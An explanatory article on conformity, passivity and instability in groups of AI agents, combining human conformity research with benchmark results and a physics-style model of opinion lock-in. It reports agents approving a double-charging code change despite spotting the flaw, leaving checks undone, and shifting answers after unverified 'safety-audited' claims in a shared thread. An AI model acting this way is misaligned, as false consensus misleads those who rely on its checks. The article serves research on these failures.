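# Conformity, passivity and instability in groups of AI agents

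## Groups of AI agents and the three ways they fail

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that acts over several steps and can use tools or send messages. A group is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another, through messages or through something they share, such as a database or code repository. Organisations have begun using such groups in finance, science and software.

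Groups of AI agents can fail in ways that an agent working alone cannot. The members may adopt one another's mistakes (conformity), leave the work to one another (passivity), or keep changing positions without reaching a decision (instability).

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. By itself it only turns text into more text, and the software around it makes it an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual parts: code that carries out the actions the model writes and feeds the results back to it, access to outside tools, and some form of memory. Many agents run in a loop in which the model writes a plan, takes an action, reads what happened and plans again. A message from another agent enters this loop as more text for the model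 to read, just as a file or a test result does.

### How builders join agents

In a debate with a vote, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and usually their reasons, and may then change its own answer. After a set number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The case for voting is statistical, and Reid and colleagues compare it to ensemble methods in machine learning, where combining several models cancels out some of their individual errors. If five agents each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five always go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is no better than one agent and costs five times as much. Debate also deliberately gives up some independence, since the agents read each other's answers before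 they vote. Builders accept this because they hope good arguments will spread faster than bad answers.

In a chain of handoffs, each agent does one step and passes its output to the next. This keeps each agent's job short and specialised, but an agent often sees only what the previous one sent, and not the material behind it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". None of the later agents looks at the chart, so the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks.

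Other builders put a manager agent over a set of workers. The manager splits the task among them and assembles the results, while each worker generally sees little beyond its own part. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that teams of agents often did worse than a single agent, but that teams helped when the task could be split into independent parts and when one agent directed the rest. Their paper had not yet been peer reviewed. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, has had good results with a manager, workers and a critic agent that looks for mistakes. His team used this arrangement to design proteins against mutated versions of the COVID-19 virus, and two looked most promising in simple laboratory tests. But the manager needs actual control. When the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a small company staffed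 by agents, he told one that it was the chief executive, but the software gave it no power over the others.

Independent agents that share an environment are a looser kind of group. A personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent may each have a lasting task and seldom exchange messages, yet each changes conditions the others encounter, such as a budget, a queue or a stock level. They may not even have a list of the other agents. Often, departments automate separately and their agents end up sharing the same systems, so nobody designed the agents as a group or expected them to outperform a single agent.

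### Five reviewers and one code change

In an invented example, a programmer submits a change to the code that charges customers' cards. If the bank's server does not reply within ten seconds, the new code sends the charge again. The flaw is that the customer pays twice if the first charge went through and only the reply was lost. Five agents review the change. Each can read the code, run tests and post a verdict in a shared thread. Tested alone, each finds the flaw 80% of the time. A builder who assumes their errors are independent will calculate that all five should miss it about once in 3,000 reviews, and will feel fairly safe.

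Suppose the first reviewer has one of its bad runs and approves the change, noting that the existing tests pass. The second has flagged the repeated charge in its own notes, but it reads the first approval and approves too, as do the rest. The thread now has five approvals and no mention of lost replies. The reviewers have shown conformity, which means changing an answer or action toward that of peers because the peers hold it, not because of new evidence. The programmer sees a unanimous vote and merges the change, though the five approvals amount to one bad check. This is a false consensus, meaning agreement on a wrong answer that someone takes as confirmation of it.

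The same five agents can let the flaw through without agreeing on anything wrong. Each comments that the code is tidy and leaves the payment logic to whichever reviewer knows payments best. Nobody runs the test with a lost reply or forms any view of the retry. This is passivity, a state in which agents that could reason, act or object leave it to others or do not do it at all.

Suppose instead that all five agents find the flaw. Two want to delete the retry, and three want to keep it and attach an identifier so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. The team's rule requires four votes out of five. The agents read each other's arguments and vote again at the same moment, and all five switch sides, so three now want deletion and two want the identifier. In the next round they all switch back. This continues until the computing budget runs out, with the change neither merged nor rejected.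 Instability means that a group keeps switching, stalls before reaching a decision, or amplifies small disturbances. An example of amplification is a remark about a variable name that sets off five rewrites, each needing a new review.

Ratliff's company provides a real-world example of agents that could not finish a conversation. He asked his agents about their weekend, they began to swap hiking stories, and he logged off. They kept planning a company outing until they had used up $30 of prepaid credits. Science News reports that when he later gave each agent a limited number of turns, they often used their turns for compliments.

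The reviewers could fail in all of these ways even if each had scored 100% alone instead of 80%, because a solo test leaves out the messages that trigger the failures. A reviewer working alone has no approvals to follow, no colleague to leave the payment logic to and no opposing camp to trade places with. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Reid and colleagues, who count conformity among six failure modes of agent groups, write that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

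Solo tests are still useful as a baseline. If all five reviewers miss the flaw when working alone, their five approvals in the thread are not evidence of conformity. The agents share a blind spot, so keeping them apart would not help them find the flaw.

### Agreement, delegation and revision that do no harm

A reviewer that changes its verdict after a peer posts a failing test is doing what builders want from a group. The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, where a person takes what others say as evidence about the world, from normative influence, where a person goes along with what others expect, for instance to win favour or avoid ridicule.

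But a verdict given without reasons can also be evidence. If reviewers are again right 80% of the time, whether or not a flaw is present, and flawed and sound changes are equally common, a reviewer that has found a flaw should put the odds at 4 to 1 that it is real. Each independent approval counts 4 to 1 the other way, so after three approvals the odds are 16 to 1 against the flaw being real, and giving way is sensible. But if the second and third approvals merely copied the first, the three count as only one. The odds are then even, and the reviewer has no good reason to drop its objection. How much an agent should defer therefore depends on how its peers reached their verdicts, which a thread of approvals usually does not show.

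A single transcript doesn't always show whether an agent's agreement is useful or mere conformity. An experimenter can help tell them apart by removing the reasons from the peers' messages and leaving only the vote tally. If the agent changes its answer just as readily for a tally of copied votes as for a worked example, the argument didn't cause the change. An agent that can point to the line of code that charges twice has better evidence than any tally.

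Delegation must similarly be distinguished from passivity. If a manager has given the payments test to one reviewer, the other four should skip it, because running it five times would be wasteful. Skipping it becomes passivity when no particular agent has the job, or when the agent that has it does nothing and the rest carry on as if it had. Some groups defer too little. Zou told Science News that even when all the agents know which of them is the expert, the group drifts toward a compromise instead of taking the expert's answer.

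The warning signs of instability are changes of position without new input and returns to a position the group had already left for a reason. A group that reverses itself three times because of three new test results is working properly. A split vote at the deadline is not necessarily a failure either. If the reviewers really disagree and somebody has arranged for a person to decide such cases, a three-to-two vote accurately reflects their views and is more useful than a forced unanimous one.

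### The human experiments behind the vocabulary

Much of this language comes from experiments on people. In the best known, described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines aloud. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People normally get fewer than 1% of such comparisons wrong, but on those trials Asch's 123 subjects chose the wrong line 36.8% of the time. Psychologists more often cite a rate of about 32%. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, uses that number to make the opposite point, that roughly 68% of the answers were independent, and about a quarter of Asch's subjects never gave in. The effect has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found error rates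 of 33% in a Swiss replication and 25% when they paid for correct answers, and they cite an average of 25% over 44 earlier replications.

Asch also varied the size and unanimity of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and further opponents added little. A single truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority cut them to 9%, so breaking unanimity helped whether or not the dissenter was right.

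Research on bystanders studies the human counterpart of passivity in agents. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom, in which one participant (a recording) appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. If five listeners each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, nearly the same as with a lone listener. But the group would be slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone bystander would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, and a group of five practically never. In groups of agents too, a drop in each member's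 effort is different from a failure of the whole group.

Research on shared effort began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer (Humphreys, *Social loafing and team sport*), who had people pull a rope alone and together. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that his pairs pulled at 93% of the sum of their individual efforts, groups of three at 85% and groups of eight at 49%. In the paper's own experiments, students clapping and shouting as loudly as they could reached 71% in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. Part of such a loss may be poor coordination, since people pull at slightly different moments. To separate this from reduced effort, Ingham and colleagues had earlier blindfolded people who were pulling alone but believed others were pulling with them. Those who believed they had one companion gave 90% of their solo effort,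 and those who believed they had two or more gave 85%. Latané and colleagues called this reduction in effort social loafing.

When a language model's answers drift toward the majority or get shorter in a group, it does not follow that the causes are the same as in people. Even among people, one outcome had several causes. Some of Asch's subjects decided that they must be wrong, some did not want to spoil his results, and some wanted to hide what they took for a defect in themselves. The bystanders who did nothing were not indifferent; many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a reference page from the open-science group FORRT, explains loafing in terms of motivation. People ease off when they expect no recognition or think their effort is redundant. Reid and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own wording. When they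 write that agents "plan", they mean that the output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they do not claim that the underlying process is the same.

The cause of conformity determines which fix will work. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative pressure would weaken when nobody could tell who had given which judgment, so a secret ballot should help a person who fears ridicule. But if an agent changes its verdict only because the text it has just read contains four approvals, hiding its name from the other agents would not help. Their verdicts would have to be hidden from it until it has posted its own.

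## Why a single agent gives in to its peers

A language model can abandon a correct answer even when nobody argues against it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked models to classify a student's proposal that a plant gains mass in proportion to its daily hours of light. The correct answer was B, a hypothesis.

The model first answers alone. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, which gives a measure of its confidence in the answer. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.7 and C ("a theory") 0.2. The experimenter then asks the same question in a new conversation, with seven lines added above the model's turn, in each of which a numbered participant answers C. The model computes its probabilities again from this longer text, and if C is now the most probable, it answers C. The participants gave no reasons, and Soffer and colleagues always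 took the most probable answer, so any change in the answer came from the seven lines and not from chance.

The participants were scripted, which Soffer and colleagues argue makes little difference because a model receives the same text whether a script or a live agent wrote it. But scripted peers never change their answers, while in a live group each agent that gives in adds a vote for the next one to read. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes simulated groups of 50 agents that got stuck on positions contrary to their members' own preferences.

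Live peers can also mislead an agent. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents debating grade-school mathematics problems and found that, after reading others' answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This doesn't show that wrong answers persuade agents more than right ones do, because agents that mostly start out right have more right answers to lose.

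### Counting the abandoned answers

The conformity rate is the share of an agent's initially correct answers that it abandons when most of its peers give a wrong answer. The counts below are invented and cover one agent answering 200 questions.

| Answer when alone | Right answer after reading peers | Peers' wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 112 | 40 | 8 | 160 |
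| Wrong | 4 | 26 | 10 | 40 |

The agent abandoned 48 of its 160 right answers, a conformity rate of 30%. This rate excludes the bottom row, because an agent that was wrong alone had no right answer to abandon. Accuracy fell from 80% to 58%, a drop of 22 points that is easily confused with the conformity rate.

Researchers also disagree about the 8 answers that went somewhere else. Soffer and colleagues count only moves to the peers' own answer, which here gives 40 out of 160, or 25%. Others count every lost answer. The stricter count is closer to what conformity means, since an agent might stumble simply because its prompt got longer and messier. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, checked for this by having the scripted peers give randomly chosen answers instead of a unanimous wrong one. The accuracy of the model they tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then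 barely changed as they added peers, while under unanimity it fell a lot. ("8B" means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.)

A conformity rate also means little if the prompt asks for agreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 55–65% for GPT-4o-mini in groups of 10 to 40 agents, but its prompt gave the dissenting agents the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in".

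### BenchForm and the effect of a shared history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly need reasoning. In four of its five protocols, six scripted peers answer before the model does. The peers answer wrongly in Wrong Guidance and correctly in Correct Guidance. Two longer protocols, Trust and Doubt, first build up a history. In Trust, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. In Doubt, they do the reverse. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct. The fifth protocol, Raw, has no peers and serves as the baseline.

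Weng and colleagues tested 11 models. For the largest model of each series, these are the percentages of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

The last of the three columns, Doubt, doesn't measure conformity, although Weng and colleagues use that term for all three. In Doubt the peers' final answer is right, so a model that errs has gone against its peers. Qwen2-7B was the most easily misled model in the test, abandoning 95.3% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, but it lost only 27.5% under Doubt because following the peers led it to the right answer. The Doubt numbers shouldn't go into an average conformity rate, but they are useful evidence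 that a bad history can make a model reject good help.

A good history made Llama3-70B three times as likely to follow its peers into an error. GPT-4o also gave in more, but Gemma2-27B gave in less. Llama3-70B's Trust rate also rose with the length of the history, from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

### Difficulty, confidence and size

Zhu and colleagues found that when models answered exam questions alone, they were more confident on the questions where they never switched to the majority's answer, however many peers they faced, than on those where they switched at least once. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

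Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, agree with earlier findings on difficulty but not on confidence. They asked 12 image-reading models which of two coloured squares matched a reference, and ran similar tests with lines and boxes of dots. They tested each model only on images it always got right alone. Most models made more errors as the number of wrong peers rose to ten, and some came to err almost every time. For a few of the large models, the error rate levelled off after three or four peers, as it does for people. Conformity rose steeply as the two colours became more similar, but a model's confidence had no consistent effect after controlling for difficulty.

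The disagreement probably comes from how Bellina and colleagues measured confidence. They used the raw score that a model computes for the right option before it turns scores into probabilities, and a high score for A is weak evidence of confidence if the score for B is nearly as high. They also excluded every image that a model ever got wrong, which may have left little variation in confidence. Zhu and colleagues' result is the better guide to ordinary questions, which vary in difficulty.

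Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine text tasks, ranging from a typed version of Asch's line comparisons to science questions and logic puzzles. When facing seven unanimous peers, the models conformed 13.3% of the time on average. Those that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone conformed 10.4% of the time, well below the roughly 32% usually cited for Asch's subjects. Each model tended to conform more on tasks that the other models found harder (an average rank correlation of 0.48).

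Lucky guesses could explain part of the difficulty effect. Suppose a model can reliably answer a third of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. On average, it will get half of the whole set right, and a third of those right answers will be lucky guesses. These guesses still count as initially correct, but the model has no basis for keeping them when its peers disagree.

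Larger models conformed less, but the pattern is weaker than the rates by size suggest. On the eight tasks where Soffer and colleagues could compare the models fully, the conformity rate was 27.8% for models of up to 4 billion parameters, 10.4% for those of 7 to 14 billion and 7.1% for those of 27 billion or more. The smallest class had only two models, and one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had a rate of 40.8% over all the tasks, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between size and conformity (−0.47) could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues argue that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the questions, but the correlation between ability and conformity was no stronger (−0.45). Both correlations became clear only when the models reasoned before answering.

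They give no rates by family because they had too few models of equal size to separate the effect of family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen) from the effect of size. BenchForm allows a rough comparison. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2-72B abandoned 28.9% of its right answers, Llama3-70B 14.7% and Llama3.1-70B 9.2%, so models of nearly the same size can differ threefold. The reason is unclear because the developers have published little about the training. None of these experiments includes a leading model of 2026, and the trend is too uneven to be a good guide to how one would behave.

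### One dissenter often isn't enough

In Asch's experiments a single truthful partner removed most of the errors. Soffer and colleagues had some of the seven peers give the right answer, and got these conformity rates, in percent:

| Wrong peers : right peers | Up to 4B | 7–14B | 27B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 : 0 | 27.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 6 : 1 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 : 2 | 25.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
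| 4 : 3 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 : 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

Having one ally did not change the conformity rate on average. All four large models conformed slightly less, but five of the 12 models conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer when it was about to lose its majority, whereas people give it up as soon as anyone contests it.

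Bellina and colleagues found a much stronger effect. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers were right, and almost disappeared when the peers were evenly split. Their main results come from one model with 32 billion parameters. At that size, an ally also helped in Soffer and colleagues' tests, but less. When Zhu and colleagues added a peer with a different wrong answer, the models most prone to conformity conformed less, much as people did in Asch's experiments when a dissenter was mistaken. But dissent doesn't always help, even with a large model. In BenchForm's Trust protocol, one dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%, so a builder can't assume that adding a single critic to a group will protect the other agents.

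### Who the peers are said to be

Soffer and colleagues then kept the wrong answers the same and changed only the labels on the peers. One sentence told the model which group it belonged to, and each peer's line carried a group name. Some labels were meaningless colours. Others said whether a peer was an AI or a human, or named its model family. A Llama model, for instance, read that it was a Llama model and that its peers were either Llama models or GPT models. Conformity rates, in percent:

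| Label on the wrong majority | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Same colour as the model | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Other colour | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| AI assistants | 17.4 | 8.1 |
| Humans | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Model's own family | 16.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Models followed a majority from their own family more than twice as often as a GPT majority giving the same answers. Most of that gap came from models following GPT majorities less often than unlabelled ones. They also followed their own family more often than unlabelled peers, but that increase could be chance, and it becomes clear only when Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed less under every label, is left out. Models followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones, so humans were the only outsiders they did not discount. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to take human input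 seriously, or that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human.

They conclude that reasoning removes most of these effects, and it does when labelled peers are compared with unlabelled ones. But when insiders are compared directly with outsiders, reasoning only shrinks the gap from nine points to two and a half (8.1% against 5.6%, averaged over the three kinds of label), and the remaining difference is very unlikely to be chance.

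An ally's group label affected conformity more than whether the ally was right. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the same group did not change conformity, but a correct ally from the other group raised it from 16.7% to 21.4%. Models sided with wrong AI peers 17.4% of the time when all seven peers were AIs, and 20.0% of the time when six were AIs and the seventh was a human who answered correctly.

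Claimed credentials worked the same way, but more strongly. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was safety-audited or safety-aligned, and that the wrong majority was too. Conformity rose to 23.5%, and rose further, to 35.8%, when a correct ally without the credential was added. The credential was one unverified sentence in a prompt, and anybody who can write to a group's shared thread could supply one.

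Bellina and colleagues had found that models conformed more to "scientists" or "judges" and less to "kids" or "chatbots". The chatbot result seems to contradict the preference for AI peers, but Bellina and colleagues told the model only what its peers were, while Soffer and colleagues also told it that it was an AI like its peers. When Bellina and colleagues assigned the model to a group, even one identified only by an arbitrary letter, it also conformed more to members of its own group.

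### Evidence, training or copying

The most charitable explanation is that models treat other answers as evidence. This fits the findings that they conform more on hard questions, when they are unsure, and toward scientists than toward children. Giving in can also be rational. If an agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and seven independent, equally accurate peers all disagree with it, then by the arithmetic used earlier for the code reviewers it should put the odds at 4,096 to 1 against its own answer. If models reasoned this way, it would be surprising that they conform so seldom.

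The use of evidence doesn't explain the effect of the colour labels. Changing the colour moved conformity from 16.4% to 4.2%, though a colour carries no information about accuracy. The effect of the outside ally is even harder to explain this way. A model that completely distrusted the other group would ignore the ally. It would move away from the right answer because an outsider gave it only if it treated outsiders as more often wrong than right, which the prompt gave it no reason to do. Where an unlabelled ally raises conformity, the model may still be using evidence, since six peers who disagree with a seventh may look more independent than seven who all agree.

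Bellina and colleagues also tested whether models conform more when told that the other participants will see their answer. Most did, compared with when they were told the answer would stay private. The peers' answers were equally good evidence in both cases, so the quality of the evidence can't explain the increase. The increase resembles what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, but models could also have learned the pattern from human writing without wanting approval.

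Training that rewards agreement does not appear to explain why models conform to their peers. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text and then tune it to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers, which can favour answers that flatter the user. Zhu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of four models, and the tuned version conformed less every time. On a separate test, the base version of Llama-3-8B went along with a user's wrong belief 63% of the time and the tuned version 25%.

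This is the best evidence against the training explanation, though it isn't conclusive. Instruction tuning changes much more than agreeableness, and rewarding agreement could still increase conformity even if the rest of the tuning reduces it. Soffer and colleagues add an argument based on their labels. A model trained to please people should follow human majorities most and would have no reason to discount a differently coloured group. Their models did not follow human majorities most, and they did discount a differently coloured group. The study tested no base models, however, so its data cannot show what tuning adds or takes away.

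A language model might also give in because it continues patterns. After six lines that end in B, another B is a likely continuation whatever the question was. Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate lines with one sentence in which an organiser says that all the earlier participants had chosen B. The prompt still included everybody's vote, but conformity fell substantially. If models only treated the votes as evidence, the wording shouldn't have mattered so much. Repetition may not be the whole cause, though, because the organiser's sentence also changed who was speaking and made the prompt less like a conversation. Zhu and colleagues also showed one example in which a model's attention fell heavily on the repeated answers, but this doesn't prove that the attention caused the error.

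Copying cannot explain everything either. In the colour experiment, the wrong letter appeared seven times under both labels. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when peers wrote conversational sentences such as "I think it is Kings" than when they gave only the answer, even though the bare answers were a more regular pattern to copy.

These experiments show that none of the three explanations is complete on its own, though a mixture of them could be right. Most of the studies only add peers who give wrong answers, which can't distinguish the explanations because all three predict more conformity. A better test would keep seven identical votes in the prompt and tell the model that six of the peers had copied the first without looking at the question. A model that weighs evidence should then count the seven votes as one, while a model that copies should be affected about as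 much as before.

Asking a model why it changed its answer doesn't reliably reveal the reason. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain answers they had changed under their peers' influence. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged that influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in 7 of 260. Qwen2-72B was not necessarily less influenced, since written explanations often leave out what changed an answer.

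### Remedies in the prompt and in the reasoning

Weng and colleagues replaced the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant with prompts that describe an independent thinker. They measured the share of initially correct answers that the models kept under both Trust and Doubt. With the new prompts, Llama3-70B kept 40.0% of these answers instead of 28.6%, and Qwen2-72B kept 68.6% instead of 57.6%.

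Asking the model to check its answer again worked much better for Llama3-70B, whose score reached 68.5%. But under Trust, it raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model tended to discard its original answer on reflection and join the majority. Rechecking gives an agent another chance to find its own mistake, but the agent can still see its peers' answers while it does so.

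Reasoning before answering has the broadest support as a way to reduce conformity. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, it cut average conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%, and a lone correct ally no longer raised any model's conformity by more than 1.2 points. Reasoning takes extra computation, so a builder who switches it off to save money may bring the conformity back. It also doesn't always work. Weng and colleagues saw Llama3-70B reason to the right answer and then state the wrong one.

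Zhu and colleagues summarised the peers' votes in one sentence, which takes less effort and needs no change to the model. They also planted a dissenter, which is riskier because a lone ally often made things worse elsewhere.

An agent that resists its peers may also resist their corrections. The independent-thinker prompts lowered rates in Weng and colleagues' Correct Guidance setting too, meaning that models corrected fewer of their wrong answers after reading their peers' responses. Soffer and colleagues cite a similar finding that reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. A builder who tests such a prompt only against wrong majorities will miss the corrections it blocks.

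## How following the majority can lock a whole group

With live peers instead of scripted ones, each agent that gives in adds to the majority that the next one sees. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that this process can lead a group to settle on an opinion that its members lean against, and to stay there for a long time.

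### Fifty agents and two opinions

The typical group had 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent replied with only that opinion's label, and its reply became its new opinion.

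The prompt contained no arguments and no instruction to agree. The agents had no memory and did not see their own current opinions. At each step, the software gave every agent a new random name and shuffled the list, so no agent could build up a reputation.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, a light version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 mini. They used 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, but six were everyday preferences such as pizza or pasta.

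The researchers tracked each group's collective opinion, m, which is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It ranges from −1 to 1. A group split 40 to 10 in favor of the first opinion has an m of 0.6.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running on Gemma 3 27B always converged on gender self-identification when they started evenly split. When they started at m = −0.4, with 70% of the agents supporting biological sex classification, some groups overcame that majority and others amplified it. From m = −0.8, the group ended up supporting biological sex classification in virtually every run.

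Some groups could not get stuck like this. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents favored renewable energy over fossil fuels in the end from every starting point, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always ended up favoring gender self-identification. Whether a group can lock therefore depends on both the model and the opinions under discussion.

### The response curve

Since the agents have no memory, an agent's choice depends only on the list it sees. De Marzo and colleagues describe that choice with a response curve, P(m), which is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion (call it A) when the collective opinion is m. For almost every model and pair, this formula fitted well:

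P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it follows even a slim majority almost every time. h is the agent's own bias when it is in a group. The agent leans towards A if h is positive and towards the other opinion, B, if h is negative.

When m equals −h, the agent is equally likely to pick either opinion. For example, an agent with h = 0.2 leans toward A, and a 60 to 40 majority for B cancels that leaning.

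The formula also describes atoms in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every atom tends to line up with all the others. In that model, β measures how cold the magnet is and h is an outside magnetic field. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use results that physicists had already worked out, though the shared formula doesn't mean that agents and atoms behave alike for the same reason.

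The curve stayed S-shaped across five wordings of the prompt and across changes in the models' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A researcher can measure the curve with one agent and a set of made-up lists, so it might be useful for predicting a group's behaviour.

### Why some groups cannot get back

Suppose the group is so large that chance averages out. At collective opinion m, a fraction P(m) of the updating agents choose A, so their answers pull the group toward a collective opinion of 2P(m) − 1. That equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops moving where its opinion already has this value:

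m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. The curve's steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once, so the group ends up in the same place wherever it starts. If β is above 1, the curve can cross three times. The group returns to either outer crossing after a small disturbance. The middle crossing separates the starting points that lead to one outer crossing from those that lead to the other.

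Now take a group that leans toward A, so that h is positive. The lowest crossing is a state in which most agents hold B, against their own leaning. As h grows, the curve shifts to the left, and this crossing and the watershed move toward each other until they meet and vanish. At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is exactly 1. The slope of tanh[β(m + h)] is β(1 − tanh²), and at a crossing the tanh equals m. So:

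β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Putting this m back into the equation for the crossings gives the range of leanings for which the group can still get stuck:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·arctanh√(1 − 1/β)

(Arctanh is the inverse of tanh.) When β is above 1 and h is within this limit, the group has a metastable state, which lasts a long time even though it goes against the members' own leaning.

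An example with β = 2 shows how sharp the limit on |h| is. Its numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. The limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The table compares two groups that lean toward A, one just within the limit and one just beyond it.

| Collective opinion m | Agents holding A | Chance of choosing A if h = 0.2 | Chance of choosing A if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
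| −0.9 | 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| −0.7 | 15% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| −0.4 | 30% | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Opinion A spreads whenever the chance of an agent choosing it is higher than the share of agents who already hold it. With h = 0.3, the chance is higher in every row, so a group that starts at −0.9 recovers. The recovery is slow because the two numbers are nearly equal around −0.75, and it takes about ten updates per agent to get back to an even split.

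With h = 0.2, a group that starts at −0.9 rises slightly and stops at about −0.87, where roughly three agents in 50 hold A. It cannot get past −0.7, because at that point 15% of agents hold A but only 11.9% of those updating choose it, so A would lose support. The group would have to start above about −0.43 to keep rising. If at least 15 of 50 agents had held A at the start, the group would have tended to climb to 0.98, with nearly all agents holding A.

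Because a real group has a limited number of agents, a run of unlikely choices can carry it over the watershed. The average wait for this grows exponentially with the size of the group. In this example, it is on the order of a hundred updates per agent for 50 agents and tens of thousands for 200. A small group is therefore less firmly locked than a large one, especially when h is close to the limit.

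### How often groups can lock

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for every model and pair and checked which pairs fell within the limit. Over 60% of the pairs fell within it for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini, and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini).

They then tested the prediction on live groups. For each of the nine models, they drew 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations per pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the side that the agents leaned against. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from the pairs whose groups recovered. This is good evidence that the formula describes these groups, since it used the choices of single agents to predict how whole groups would develop.

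The percentages are less informative than the boundary because they also count pairs with h close to zero, as it might be for pizza and pasta. A group choosing between such a pair can lock on either side, but neither outcome goes much against its leaning. The percentages also depend on the prompt, since changing the wording shifted β and h enough that a pair could lock under one prompt and recover under another.

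### Tipping a group and then leaving

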